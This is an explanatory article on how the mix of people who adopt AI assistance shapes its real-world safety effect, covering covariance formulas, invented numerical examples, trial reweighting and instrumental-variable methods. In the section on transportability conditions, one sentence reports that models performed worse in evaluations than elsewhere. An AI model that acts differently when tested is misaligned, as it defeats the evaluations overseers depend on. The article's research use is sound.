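# How the mix of users who adopt AI assistance determines its real-world safety effect

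## How the mix of users enters a safety estimate

AI assistance is software that helps a person with a task, such as holding a car in its lane or deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor. The safety effect of such a tool is the change in harm that results from people using it. Researchers estimate this effect mainly with benchmarks and randomised controlled trials. A benchmark scores a model's outputs on a fixed set of test questions, with no real user present. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people to have the tool or go without it, then compares what happens to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks.

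A trial comes closer to measuring an AI assistant's real-world safety effect, but only for people whom the researchers assigned. After release, researchers no longer decide who uses the tool. Some people adopt it at once, others never do, and the two groups may differ in ways that affect harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It argues that understanding the risk requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system.

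Part of that gap is arithmetic. Suppose a well-run trial on a representative sample finds that a tool reduces harm on average. Harm can still rise once the tool is on sale, even if the tool and each person's response to it stay the same, because the people for whom it increases harm may be the most eager to use it.

### Four quantities and a formula

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the tool and the same person's outcome without it. The outcome here is harm, so a negative effect means the tool reduces harm. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers compare groups. The average effect is the mean treatment effect over everyone in a stated population, whether or not they would choose the tool. The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses the tool, and the effect on adopters is the mean treatment effect among those who use it.

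A trial that samples the whole population, and in which everyone given the tool uses it, estimates the tool's average effect. After release, however, the effect on the population is the adoption rate multiplied by the average effect on adopters. In a hospital experiment in China, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) offered a random half of certain physicians' patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Across everyone with access, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. Among patients who used the chatbot because they had access, the estimated fall was 27 points, which multiplied by the 17% adoption rate gives the 4.6-point fall across everyone with access.

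Both numbers are correct. The 4.6-point figure is useful to a hospital manager deciding whether to offer the chatbot, while the 27-point figure is more useful to a patient about to open it. Economists call the latter a local average treatment effect, a concept that is important to the argument about self-selection. Neither figure is the average effect across all patients, because the experiment contains no information about what the chatbot would have done to the 83% who ignored it, and users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than those who ignored it. Neither figure measures harm either, and Chen and colleagues decline to judge whether fewer prescriptions left patients better or worse off.

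To see where the mix of users comes in, divide the population into groups. For each group, multiply its share of the population by its adoption rate and by the tool's effect on its members, then add up:

> change in harm = sum over groups of (population share × adoption rate × effect)

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) also writes the effect on adopters as this sum divided by the overall adoption rate, and compares it with the average effect, which weights each group by its size alone. The two differ only in whom they average over.

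The formula assumes that, within each group, people who adopt the tool respond to it, on average, as the others would have. If the loneliest members of a vulnerable group are both the most likely to adopt a chatbot and the most harmed by it, a single figure for the whole group understates the harm, and the analyst needs smaller groups.

The gap between the average effect and the effect on adopters now takes two lines of algebra. The sum above is the population mean of a product, adoption times effect. The mean of any product equals the product of the two means plus their covariance, which is a measure of how far the two things rise and fall together. So:

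> change in harm = mean adoption × average effect + Cov(adoption, effect)

Divide both sides by mean adoption, and the left side becomes the change in harm per adopter:

> effect per adopter = average effect + Cov(adoption, effect) / mean adoption

*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) applies the same identity to people who volunteer for experiments. In that case, the covariance is between the effect and the probability of joining the trial. The algebra is the same for adopting a tool as for joining a trial.

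The difficulty comes entirely from the last term. That term is zero if the tool has the same effect on everyone or if every group adopts it at the same rate. It matters only when adoption rates and effects are correlated across groups.

### An invented example

Take a population with two groups. All the numbers are made up.

| | Share of population | Adoption rate | Effect on harm, per 1,000 users |
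|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 90% | 20% | −1 |
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 60% | +6 |

Suppose 10% of people are vulnerable, meaning that using the tool is more likely to harm them. If the tool causes 6 additional harms per 1,000 vulnerable users and prevents 1 per 1,000 other users, the average effect is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 6, or −0.3 harms per 1,000 users. A trial that gave the tool to a representative sample, and was large enough to detect so small a change, would show that it prevents harm on average.

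When it is released to a million people, 180,000 of the 900,000 ordinary people adopt it and suffer 180 fewer harms than they would have without it. Of the 100,000 vulnerable people, 60,000 adopt it and suffer 360 more. The net result is 180 extra harms among 240,000 adopters, or +0.75 per 1,000. The covariance formula gives the same answer. The covariance, 0.252, divided by mean adoption, 0.24, is 1.05, and adding that to the population average effect of −0.3 gives +0.75.

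With these effects and shares, the tool increases overall harm if vulnerable people adopt it at more than one and a half times the ordinary rate. In this example, they adopt it at three times that rate. Whether harm rises depends on the ratio between the two rates. Halving everyone's adoption would halve the added harm but leave the effect per adopter at +0.75.

The same arithmetic can also favour the tool. Suppose that a few years later half of all ordinary people use it, while use among the vulnerable stays at 60%. The tool now prevents 450 harms and causes 360, so it has gone from a net harm to a modest net benefit, even though the tool itself hasn't changed. An estimate of a tool's safety in the population therefore needs to state its date as well as the tool's version.

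There is plenty of evidence that AI assistance affects people differently, though most of it concerns productivity. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review comparing the performance of AI tools with people's expectations, found uneven effects in every domain it covered. In one study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of that gain went to less experienced agents, while the most experienced gained less and occasionally did slightly worse work.

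The evidence on safety is thinner. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), a language model rated the health and finance advice of three leading chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for invented users whose profiles professionals had written. The generic score was about 5 ("safe"), but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Nobody acted on the advice, and the team did not validate the model's ratings against a large set of human judgments, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. But scores dropped for all three chatbots in both subjects, which is a reason to doubt tests built around an average user.

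Adoption also varies. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a running review of research, cites a study of 18,000 Danish workers in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work. Adopters in the study had earned more than non-adopters before ChatGPT existed.

The covariance between demand for AI assistance and its effect remains unsettled, and it may not always point towards harm. The review of the expectation-realisation gap reports that AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes, save the most time for doctors who are slow at paperwork. If slow doctors are also the keenest to have one, adopters will gain more than the average doctor would. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more direct test. Participants making a series of decisions could ask to discuss each one with an AI, and the analysis compared the AI's influence on the decisions they wanted to discuss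 with its influence on those they did not. If anything, people wanted advice where it did more to bring their choices together, contrary to the worry that they would seek it where it did least. This result concerns selection between tasks rather than between people, but few studies have measured demand and effect together.

The covariance term can also be small when selection is obvious. Andrews and Oster reanalysed a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre, where about half the staff volunteered. The volunteers had longer commutes than the workforce as a whole, and more of them had children. Adjusting for such differences raised the estimated gain in job performance only from 0.271 to 0.289. Unmeasured differences could still matter, but they would eliminate the gain only if their effect were many times larger than that of the measured differences and in the opposite direction.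 In Farahat's data on job postings, by contrast, the covariance is large. Remote work is most common in the industries where it adds least to pay, so the pay premium for remote jobs is about 40% smaller than the premium office jobs would get if they became remote.

### Selection on risk and selection on effect

So far the example includes only the change in harm that the tool causes, but people also come to harm without it. Suppose that before the tool arrives, ordinary people suffer 2 harms per 1,000 and vulnerable people suffer 20.

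Three-quarters of adopters are ordinary people and one-quarter are vulnerable. They would suffer 6.5 harms per 1,000 without the tool and suffer 7.25 with it, so the tool adds 0.75. Non-adopters, nearly all of whom are ordinary people, suffer 2.95. An analyst who compares the two groups after release finds a gap of 4.3 per 1,000 and may conclude that the tool more than doubles the risk, but 3.55 of that gap existed before anyone used the tool, because more of the adopters are vulnerable.

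Two kinds of selection are at work. Selection on risk means that adopters differ from non-adopters in how likely harm was before they used the tool. Selection on effect means that they differ in how much the tool helps or harms them. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* makes the general point that, without random assignment, a simple comparison of users and non-users is open to a bias from each. In the example the gap splits exactly:

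> 4.30 = −0.30 (average effect) + 1.05 (selection on effect) + 3.55 (selection on risk)

Selection on risk and selection on effect call for different responses. Selection on risk is an error in the comparison, which a better comparison group removes. It does not by itself change what the tool does to anyone. Selection on effect changes how many people are harmed, and would do so even if every analyst had perfect data.

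Each can occur alone. If the tool cut harm by 0.3 per 1,000 for everyone, with prior risks and adoption rates unchanged, adopters would have 6.2 harms per 1,000 against 2.95 for non-adopters. The tool would look harmful even though it helped every user. If instead both groups had the same prior risk and the tool had its original effects, the gap between adopters and non-adopters would shrink to 0.75 per 1,000, and the tool would cause all of it.

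Selection on risk can also hide harm that the tool causes. The prior risks could be reversed, with ordinary people starting at 20 per 1,000 and those whom the tool harms starting at 2, because a person can be safe in ordinary life and still respond badly to one product. Adopters would then show 16.25 harms per 1,000 and non-adopters about 19. Adopters would look safer even though the tool adds 0.75 harms per 1,000 to their rate.

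Health insurance is a well-studied case of the distinction. The familiar worry is selection on risk, in which sicker people buy more cover. In *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues used the records of employees at one firm and found evidence that people also choose cover partly according to how much more care they expect to use once they have it. A plan with a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) therefore tends to attract employees whose spending it would change little. Someone who ignores this can overestimate how much a firm will save by adding such a plan. A safety forecast goes wrong in the same way when it applies a trial's average effect to whoever chooses to use the assistant.

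### Intensity of use and harm to third parties

The formula treats adoption as a yes or no, but adopters use AI in different amounts, and those amounts can differ between groups as much as adoption does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows software developers at a company as they take up AI coding tools. Their output rises in the first month and keeps rising with accumulated use, so a single before-and-after figure understates the effect and doesn't show how it grows. This finding is about output, but if harm also builds up with use, a trial that holds everyone to the same modest level of use will miss part of it.

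In the invented example, suppose the vulnerable users spend twice as long with the tool as they did in the trial, and the harm to them doubles as well, from +6 to +12. The effect per adopter then triples, from +0.75 to +2.25, even though the adoption rate stays at 24%. Real harms need not grow in proportion to use. Some may appear only past a threshold, and others may fade as people learn. Either way, the estimate must account for how much each group uses the tool and how the effect changes with use.

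Harm to third parties needs a separate term because a treatment effect, as defined above, compares only a person's own outcomes with and without the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented, which harm the victim but not the user. Even a very small number of dangerous users, meaning people more likely to harm others with the tool, can add substantial harm. If one adopter in 10,000 uses the tool to injure 20 other people, that adds 2 harms per 1,000 adopters, more than twice the harm that adopters in the earlier example do to themselves.

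Effects on bystanders are also hard to measure, because the people who go without a tool are the natural comparison group. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which groups of three bargained with optional AI help, some people who chose not to let an AI bargain for them did well. This may be partly because they benefited from the AI's presence in the market, and it seems to be partly because the best bargainers preferred to play for themselves. The experiment could not fully separate the two explanations.

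Chen and colleagues planned for this problem at the hospital by also randomising physicians, so that some saw no patients with chatbot access. Patients without access fared the same whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it. This suggests that the third-party term was close to zero in that clinic. It is weak evidence about what would happen if nearly everyone used the chatbot, because only 17% of patients who were offered it did.

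### Where the disagreement lies

Most people who work on these questions would accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about which part is likely to go wrong in practice, and so about what to measure first.

One approach is to trust controlled tests, on the view that a careful trial measures the effects correctly and that they mostly carry over to the people who later use the tool. The covariance is then a correction to make when there is evidence for it. A second approach is to look first at who adopts the tool. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* argues, for productivity, that controlled studies set aside who chooses to use AI, how much and how well, and that these factors largely determine the total impact. Applied to safety, the argument would be that adoption rates matter most, and a trial holds them fixed by design. A third approach is to look first at how behaviour changes. Its supporters doubt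 that the effect is a fixed property of a person and a tool, because people who feel protected may take less care (offsetting behaviour). In that case, the −1 and the +6 could change after release.

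## The case for trusting controlled tests

In the invented example, an analyst who compared adopters with non-adopters found 4.3 extra harms per 1,000, most of which the tool did not cause. A randomised trial in the same population would avoid that mistake. About one person in ten in each arm would be vulnerable, so people without the tool would suffer 3.8 harms per 1,000 and people with it 3.5, an average effect of −0.3. Random assignment removes selection on risk even if nobody knows which participants are vulnerable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats it as the only credible way to estimate the causal effect of access to an AI tool.

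Developers can also run benchmarks before a model has any users, whereas adoption data arrive only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. When two models get the same questions and are scored the same way, a difference in their scores comes from the models. Supporters of controlled tests would therefore start with the controlled result and correct it for the expected users.

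The size of the correction needed depends on how differently people respond. Evidence from outside AI is fairly encouraging. *Online panels in social science research* reports that effects found among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, usually replicate in nationally representative samples of Americans. One exception is that asking Americans to consider God's views makes them more opposed to abortion, but doesn't have this effect on Mechanical Turk workers, who are largely atheist. Most of these experiments measure an attitude minutes after a prompt, so they are weak evidence about harm that builds up over months with a chatbot.

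### Reweighting a trial to the expected users

When people respond differently to the tool, researchers can still use the trial if the differences depend on traits they have measured. Suppose a trial recruits 20,000 people from the invented population, 18,000 of them ordinary and 2,000 vulnerable, and gives half of each group the tool. For simplicity, assume that the rates of harm in the trial exactly match the true rates.

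| | People in each arm | Harms with tool | Harms without | Weight | Weighted harms with tool | Weighted harms without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 9 | 18 | 0.83 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Vulnerable | 1,000 | 26 | 20 | 2.5 | 65 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 35 | 38 | | 72.5 | 65 |

Before weighting, the trial had 35 harms with AI assistance and 38 without, a difference of −0.3 per 1,000. But vulnerable people made up only 10% of the trial and are expected to make up 25% of users. Each participant's weight is therefore their group's share of expected users divided by its share of the trial, which is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83 for ordinary people and 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 for vulnerable people. The weighted harms are 72.5 with assistance and 65 without, so the effect on adopters is +0.75 per 1,000.

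An analyst does not need to repeat the trial when the mix of users changes. If half of all ordinary people later adopt the tool, as in the earlier example, the analyst changes the two weights and gets −0.18 per 1,000.

With many traits, a table of groups becomes unmanageable. Researchers usually pool the trial participants with a sample of the target population and fit a model that predicts which of the two each person came from. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes this procedure. Each trial participant then gets a weight equal to the odds of belonging to the target population. Medical researchers use such weights routinely. For instance, *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* gives more weight to participants whose characteristics are more common in the target population than in the trial.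 When the trial contains very few people of some kind, the weights can become extreme, and a handful of participants then determine the result.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this approach to AI evaluation. It considers a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older and female, but whose safety ratings come from crowdworkers, who tend to be young and educated. The method combines reweighting with a model that predicts how the missing raters would have scored each answer, and it gives a valid estimate if either part is good enough. However, it corrects estimates of how people would rate the chatbot's answers, not estimates of how those answers affect people.

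### The conditions

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, state what must hold for a trial result to carry over to a target population. Let X stand for the measured traits. If the target population is the tool's adopters, two conditions matter most:

> average effect among trial participants with traits X = average effect among adopters with traits X
>
> every combination of traits X found among adopters has some chance of being in the trial

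If the trial is representative within each group, the first condition means that adoption is uncorrelated with the effect of assistance among users with the same measured traits. The formula for the change in harm already assumes this within each group.

To meet the first condition, researchers need to measure only the traits that both differ between the two populations and change the effect, as *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) explains. A long commute may make people keener to adopt a tool, but researchers can leave it out if the tool has the same effect for long and short commutes.

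Degtiar and Rose add a third condition, that the tool must be the same inside and outside the study, and its effect must not depend on whether it is being studied or on how many other people use it. AI may fail this condition in an unusual way, because the *model* may act differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere.

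Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals*, call the first two conditions strong and untestable. They applied reweighting and related methods to a heart-surgery trial that 780 of 2,099 eligible patients had agreed to join. Using seven clinical traits, they estimated that about 18% of all eligible patients would die within ten years with surgery and about 20% without it. Every method gave similar figures, so the choice of model mattered little. But this agreement can't show that the seven traits were enough, because every method relied on them.

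### How reweighting fails

Suppose half of the vulnerable people in the invented population are socially isolated, and nobody records it. The tool adds 12 harms per 1,000 among isolated people and none among the other vulnerable people, so the average for the vulnerable group is still +6. 90% of the isolated people adopt the tool and 30% of the others do, so the group's adoption rate is still 60%. Neither the trial's results nor the weights change, so reweighting still gives +0.75.

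But 45,000 of the 60,000 vulnerable adopters are isolated, and they suffer 540 extra harms. Ordinary adopters avoid 180. The tool therefore adds 360 harms among 240,000 people, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is twice the forecast. The random assignment and the sampling were sound, and a larger trial would only make the wrong forecast more precise. If the vulnerable people whom the tool helps were the keenest to adopt it, reweighting would instead overstate the harm.

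An analyst can sometimes work around missing user data. Suppose the trial recorded isolation but the company's data on its users do not. The analyst can calculate the result for every possible share of isolated people among vulnerable adopters. In this example, the tool does net harm if that share is above a quarter, and the company may be confident that it is without knowing the exact share.

After release, analysts can partly check such forecasts. *From sample average treatment effect to population average treatment effect* (Hartman, Grieve and colleagues, 2015) derives tests of the assumptions behind them. If the assumptions hold, trial participants who got the treatment should, after reweighting, fare the same as people who take it in ordinary life. In the example, the reweighted participants suffer 7.25 harms per 1,000, while real adopters would suffer 8 if isolation makes no difference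 to prior risk. From the mismatch, the analyst could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the adopters responded differently to the tool or were already at higher risk.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group missing from the trial, because there is nobody to apply the weight to. If the trial team had turned vulnerable people away, perhaps to protect them, it would have found an effect of −1 per 1,000 and forecast 240 fewer harms among 240,000 adopters. In the original example, the tool causes 180 more harms. For traits measured on a scale, *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) similarly requires that the target population's values fall within the trial's range.

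Degtiar and Rose cite cancer trials, where African Americans are widely underrepresented despite having a higher risk of many cancers. A doctor may have to apply a trial's results to kinds of patients it never included. They add that a trial can also lose a group partway through, when patients with severe side effects drop out and those who tolerated the drug remain. A chatbot trial that lost its most distressed participants would have the same defect, and could make the chatbot look safest where it did the most harm.

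### What the trial guidelines require

Researchers can prevent some of these failures when they design the trial. Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover target population and scope. Researchers should define the population they want to learn about separately from the sample they recruit. They should describe that population by expertise and familiarity with AI, and report how well the sample matches it, overall and in each arm. They should also say where the findings should not be applied.

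Reweighting requires data on participants' characteristics. Under the guidelines, researchers should record these, including previous use of AI, before random assignment, and choose in advance which groups to compare. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as large a sample as testing the average effect. In the invented trial, vulnerable participants had 26 harms with the tool and 20 without. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, yet the conclusion after reweighting depends on it.

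The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. It lists the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period, and ends with a statement that generalisation beyond that scope needs more evidence. A result stated this way is a good input to a safety forecast, but it is not by itself a claim about the people who later adopt the tool.

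The guidelines focus on human performance and name AI literacy and expertise as the traits most likely to change an AI tool's effect. That is plausible for coding or diagnosis, but in safety work, isolation or illness may matter more, and neither is on the list of characteristics to record at the start. No one has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI tests in general, makes a similar demand, asking evaluators to name the populations and settings that a test represents poorly.

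### Scoring the same advice for different users

Recruiting vulnerable people for a trial is slow and may be unethical, so Kempermann and colleagues used fictional people instead. They chose four themes in health, such as diet and substance use, and four in personal finance, such as debt. They gathered 2,700 posts from Reddit, used language models to turn the advice-seeking ones into general questions, and kept six questions per theme. One question was what someone should do to lose weight if they don't like gyms or expensive diet plans.

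Professionals with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They described each client using 14 factors, including income, debt, health and social network. For each theme, the team kept three profiles at each vulnerability level, 72 in all.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, answered the questions without knowing anything about the user. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. Each time, it rated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the safeguards were, and combined these ratings into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

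| | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

The generic score slightly understates how safe the answers are for people with money, health and friends, and greatly overstates it for people without them. One highly vulnerable client is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the weight-loss question recommends eating less and weighing oneself once or twice a week, either of which could trigger a relapse, and mentions disordered eating only at the end.

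A second case is less convincing. A gig worker with credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the answer for suggesting a savings account, but it also recommends paying off high-interest debt.

The instructions for rating answers against a profile allowed o3 to score answers one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. The drop for highly vulnerable users was between 1.8 and 2.2 points, so up to about half of it may come from the instructions, which would leave a drop of roughly a point.

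Real users often mention facts about themselves, which might lead a model to give safer advice. To test this, the team added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question. They ordered the facts either by how much professionals thought they mattered for safe advice or by how likely regular chatbot users said they were to mention them. The order made no significant difference, mainly because the two groups picked nearly the same facts.

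Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4 when the question included five facts. The gap between the generic score and the profile-based score shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from about 2.1 to 1.4 in health. Kempermann and colleagues call the improvement slight, which seems too harsh for finance, where more than half of the gap closed. Advice to the most vulnerable clients was still less safe than the generic score indicated. What people type may also differ from what they say they would disclose.

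Ratings like these can roughly substitute for the effect column in the invented example's table, but they provide no data for the adoption column. The average safety rating of the advice real users receive could be anywhere from about 3 to above 5, depending on who asks. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that chatbots are becoming an important source of advice for vulnerable people who struggle to reach a professional. If so, the low scores deserve extra weight. However, the study did not measure who asks, and its three profiles per level are not a sample of any population.

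### What benchmarks leave unmeasured

Most benchmarks provide less than this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. About two-thirds test a single exchange, although many harms develop over a conversation. Yu and colleagues also note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. The formula needs harms per user, so a benchmark score can't simply be entered as the effect.

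The test questions may also be unrepresentative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use, a model that passes may still be unsafe in use. According to the same paper, the test requests could still be close to what real attackers type, as they are meant to be. For ordinary conversation, even deciding what a test should resemble is difficult. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that what users type next may depend on the model's replies and the interface's design.

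Yu and colleagues propose a correction much like reweighting. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how often real users make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so their estimated exposure is about six times as high, at roughly 7 per 100,000 queries compared with 1 for self-harm.

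Yu and colleagues then extend the method to American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. After allowing for severity, they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, a difference that the benchmark score alone would not have shown. These figures illustrate the method and are not counts of harm. They combine survey estimates with assumptions about how often teenagers use chatbots.

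The calculation accounts for adoption only through market share. It assumes that teenagers on every platform are equally likely to be suicidal and talk to the chatbot equally often. If the teenagers most at risk prefer one chatbot, or spend more time with it than others do, the estimate will not reflect that.

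## The case that self-selection decides the outcome

Economists who study choice see the mix of users as the result of people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the tool to do for them. Reweighting takes that mix as given. If the economists are right, who adopts the tool is linked to its effect, often through traits that no researcher has recorded.

### Sorting by expected gain

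The idea goes back to the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described workers choosing between hunting and fishing. Workers took up whichever paid them more, so the average income of those who fish doesn't show what the hunters would earn if they switched. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that under Roy's original assumption about the distribution of skills, free choice leaves earnings less unequal than random assignment to occupations would. Most of the model's main implications survive a somewhat weaker assumption.

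Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, write the choice in a more general form. Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the treatment, Y₀ the outcome without it and C the cost of taking it up, with higher outcomes being better. The person takes it up if

> Y₁ − Y₀ − C ≥ 0

In Roy's model, the cost C is zero. In a decision about college, C includes tuition and any dislike of studying. People seldom know the gain or the cost in advance, so in a more realistic version of the model they compare the expected gain with the expected cost, given what they know at the time.

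Let the outcome be safety, and let C be zero. People then adopt an AI assistant only if they expect it to protect them, and if they judge correctly, adopters gain more than the average person would. Heckman and Vytlacil call this difference a sorting gain. A trial that gave the tool to everyone would therefore understate how much it protects its users after release. Self-selection becomes a reason for pessimism when people adopt the tool for some other reason, such as company or speed, and that reason is strongest among the people whom the tool harms. Such attractions enter the inequality above as a negative C, so people may adopt the tool even when they expect it to make them less safe.

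### Compliers and the ratio formula

Researchers can't see expected gains, but Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed what they can learn from an instrument, which is something that changes whether people take up a treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. One of their examples is the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era. The lottery gave each birth date a random number, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve. To estimate the effect of military service on later earnings, a researcher compares the earnings of men with low and high numbers, then divides by the difference in how many served. With an offer of an AI tool in place of the lottery, the formula is:

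> local effect = (mean outcome with offer − mean outcome without offer) / (adoption with offer − adoption without offer)

Dividing the 4.6-point fall in prescriptions at the Chinese hospital by the 17% adoption rate gives a fall of 27 points. This ratio is the average effect among compliers, the people who use the tool if offered it and would not otherwise. It contains no information about the effect on always-takers, who use the tool with or without the offer, or on never-takers, who don't use it either way.

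Imbens and Angrist's result depends on two conditions. The first is that the offer changes adoption and is unrelated to how people would fare with or without the tool and to how they would respond to an offer. Researchers can check only that adoption changes, and randomising the offer does not guarantee the rest. If men with low lottery numbers had stayed in college to avoid the draft, the lottery would have affected their earnings through education as well as military service. Offering a chatbot together with a leaflet on mental health would create the same problem, because the leaflet could help people who never open the chatbot.

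The second condition is monotonicity, which means that the offer may lead people to start using AI assistance or to stop, but not both. Baker (2020), in *Latent class instrumental variables and the monotonicity assumption*, notes that he and a colleague, Lindeman, arrived at it independently. Suppose an employer endorses an AI assistant, and in response 20% of the staff start using it while 10% stop because they suspect the employer will read their conversations. The tool prevents 4 harms per 1,000 among those who start and had been preventing 8 per 1,000 among those who stop. Across the whole staff, the endorsement prevents 0.8 harms per 1,000 through those who start and adds 0.8 through those who stop, so the formula gives zero even though the tool protects people in both groups.

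Imbens and Angrist give a realistic case in which monotonicity is likely to fail. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. Even if applicants are assigned to the officials at random, the stricter official will admit some people whom the more lenient one would reject if the two weigh several criteria differently. The formula then no longer isolates the programme's effect on any of the applicants.

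Even when both conditions hold, changing the offer changes who the compliers are. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a centre that simplified its consent procedure in 1997, during an American cancer-screening trial. In the matched sample, the share of people assigned to a bowel examination who had it rose from 52% before the change to 79% afterwards. The examination lowered the rate of colorectal cancer by an estimated 0.62 percentage points among people who would attend under either procedure, and raised it by an estimated 1.46 points among those who would attend only under the simpler one. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. Still, a weak or absent benefit among the extra attenders would help explain why the measured benefit of being assigned to screening did not grow when attendance rose.

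### An effect for every level of reluctance

Heckman and Vytlacil rank everyone by reluctance to adopt, u, from 0 for the keenest person to 1 for the most reluctant. Someone at u = 0.3 adopts once the tool is attractive enough for 30% of people to adopt it. The marginal treatment effect is the mean effect among people at a given rank. Vytlacil proved in 2002 that Imbens and Angrist's conditions are equivalent to assuming that such a ranking exists. Averaging the marginal effect over different ranges of u gives the average effect for everyone, the effect on adopters and the local effect of any offer.

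In a new invented example, let the change in harm per 1,000 people at rank u be

> 3 − 8u

The tool adds 3 harms per 1,000 among the keenest people and prevents 5 per 1,000 among the most reluctant. It starts to protect people at rank u = 0.375. The effect changes linearly with rank, so the average effect over any range of ranks equals the effect at the midpoint of that range.

| Question | Ranks | Change in harm per 1,000 |
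|---|---|---|
| What would the tool do if everyone used it? | 0 to 1 | −1 |
| What does it do to its users at 25% adoption? | 0 to 0.25 | +2 |
| What would it do to the people not yet using it? | 0.25 to 1 | −2 |
| What does it do to people brought in by an offer that raises adoption to 50%? | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 |
| What does it do to the next person to adopt at 25%? | 0.25 | +1 |

Three teams could study the same tool correctly and get different results. A trial in which everyone uses the tool as assigned could show that it prevents harm, a study of current users could show that it causes harm, and a trial that offers it to a random half of the population could show no effect. A regulator thinking of withdrawing the tool at 25% adoption needs the result for current users, while a company planning a free offer needs the result from the trial that offered it. A phone maker that wants to switch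 the tool on for everybody should look at the effect on the people it would add, which is −2.

At adoption rate p, the net harm across the whole population is 3p − 4p² per 1,000 people. It is 0.5 at 25% adoption, peaks at about 0.56 at 37.5%, and returns to 0.5 at 50%. It reaches zero at 75%, and at full adoption the tool prevents 1 harm per 1,000. Early monitoring would therefore show net harm from a tool that would protect people on balance if nearly everyone used it. A fee could make the tool look even more harmful. If it cut adoption from 25% to 10% by driving away the least keen users, total harm would fall by about half, but the average harm among users would rise from 2 to 2.6 per 1,000.

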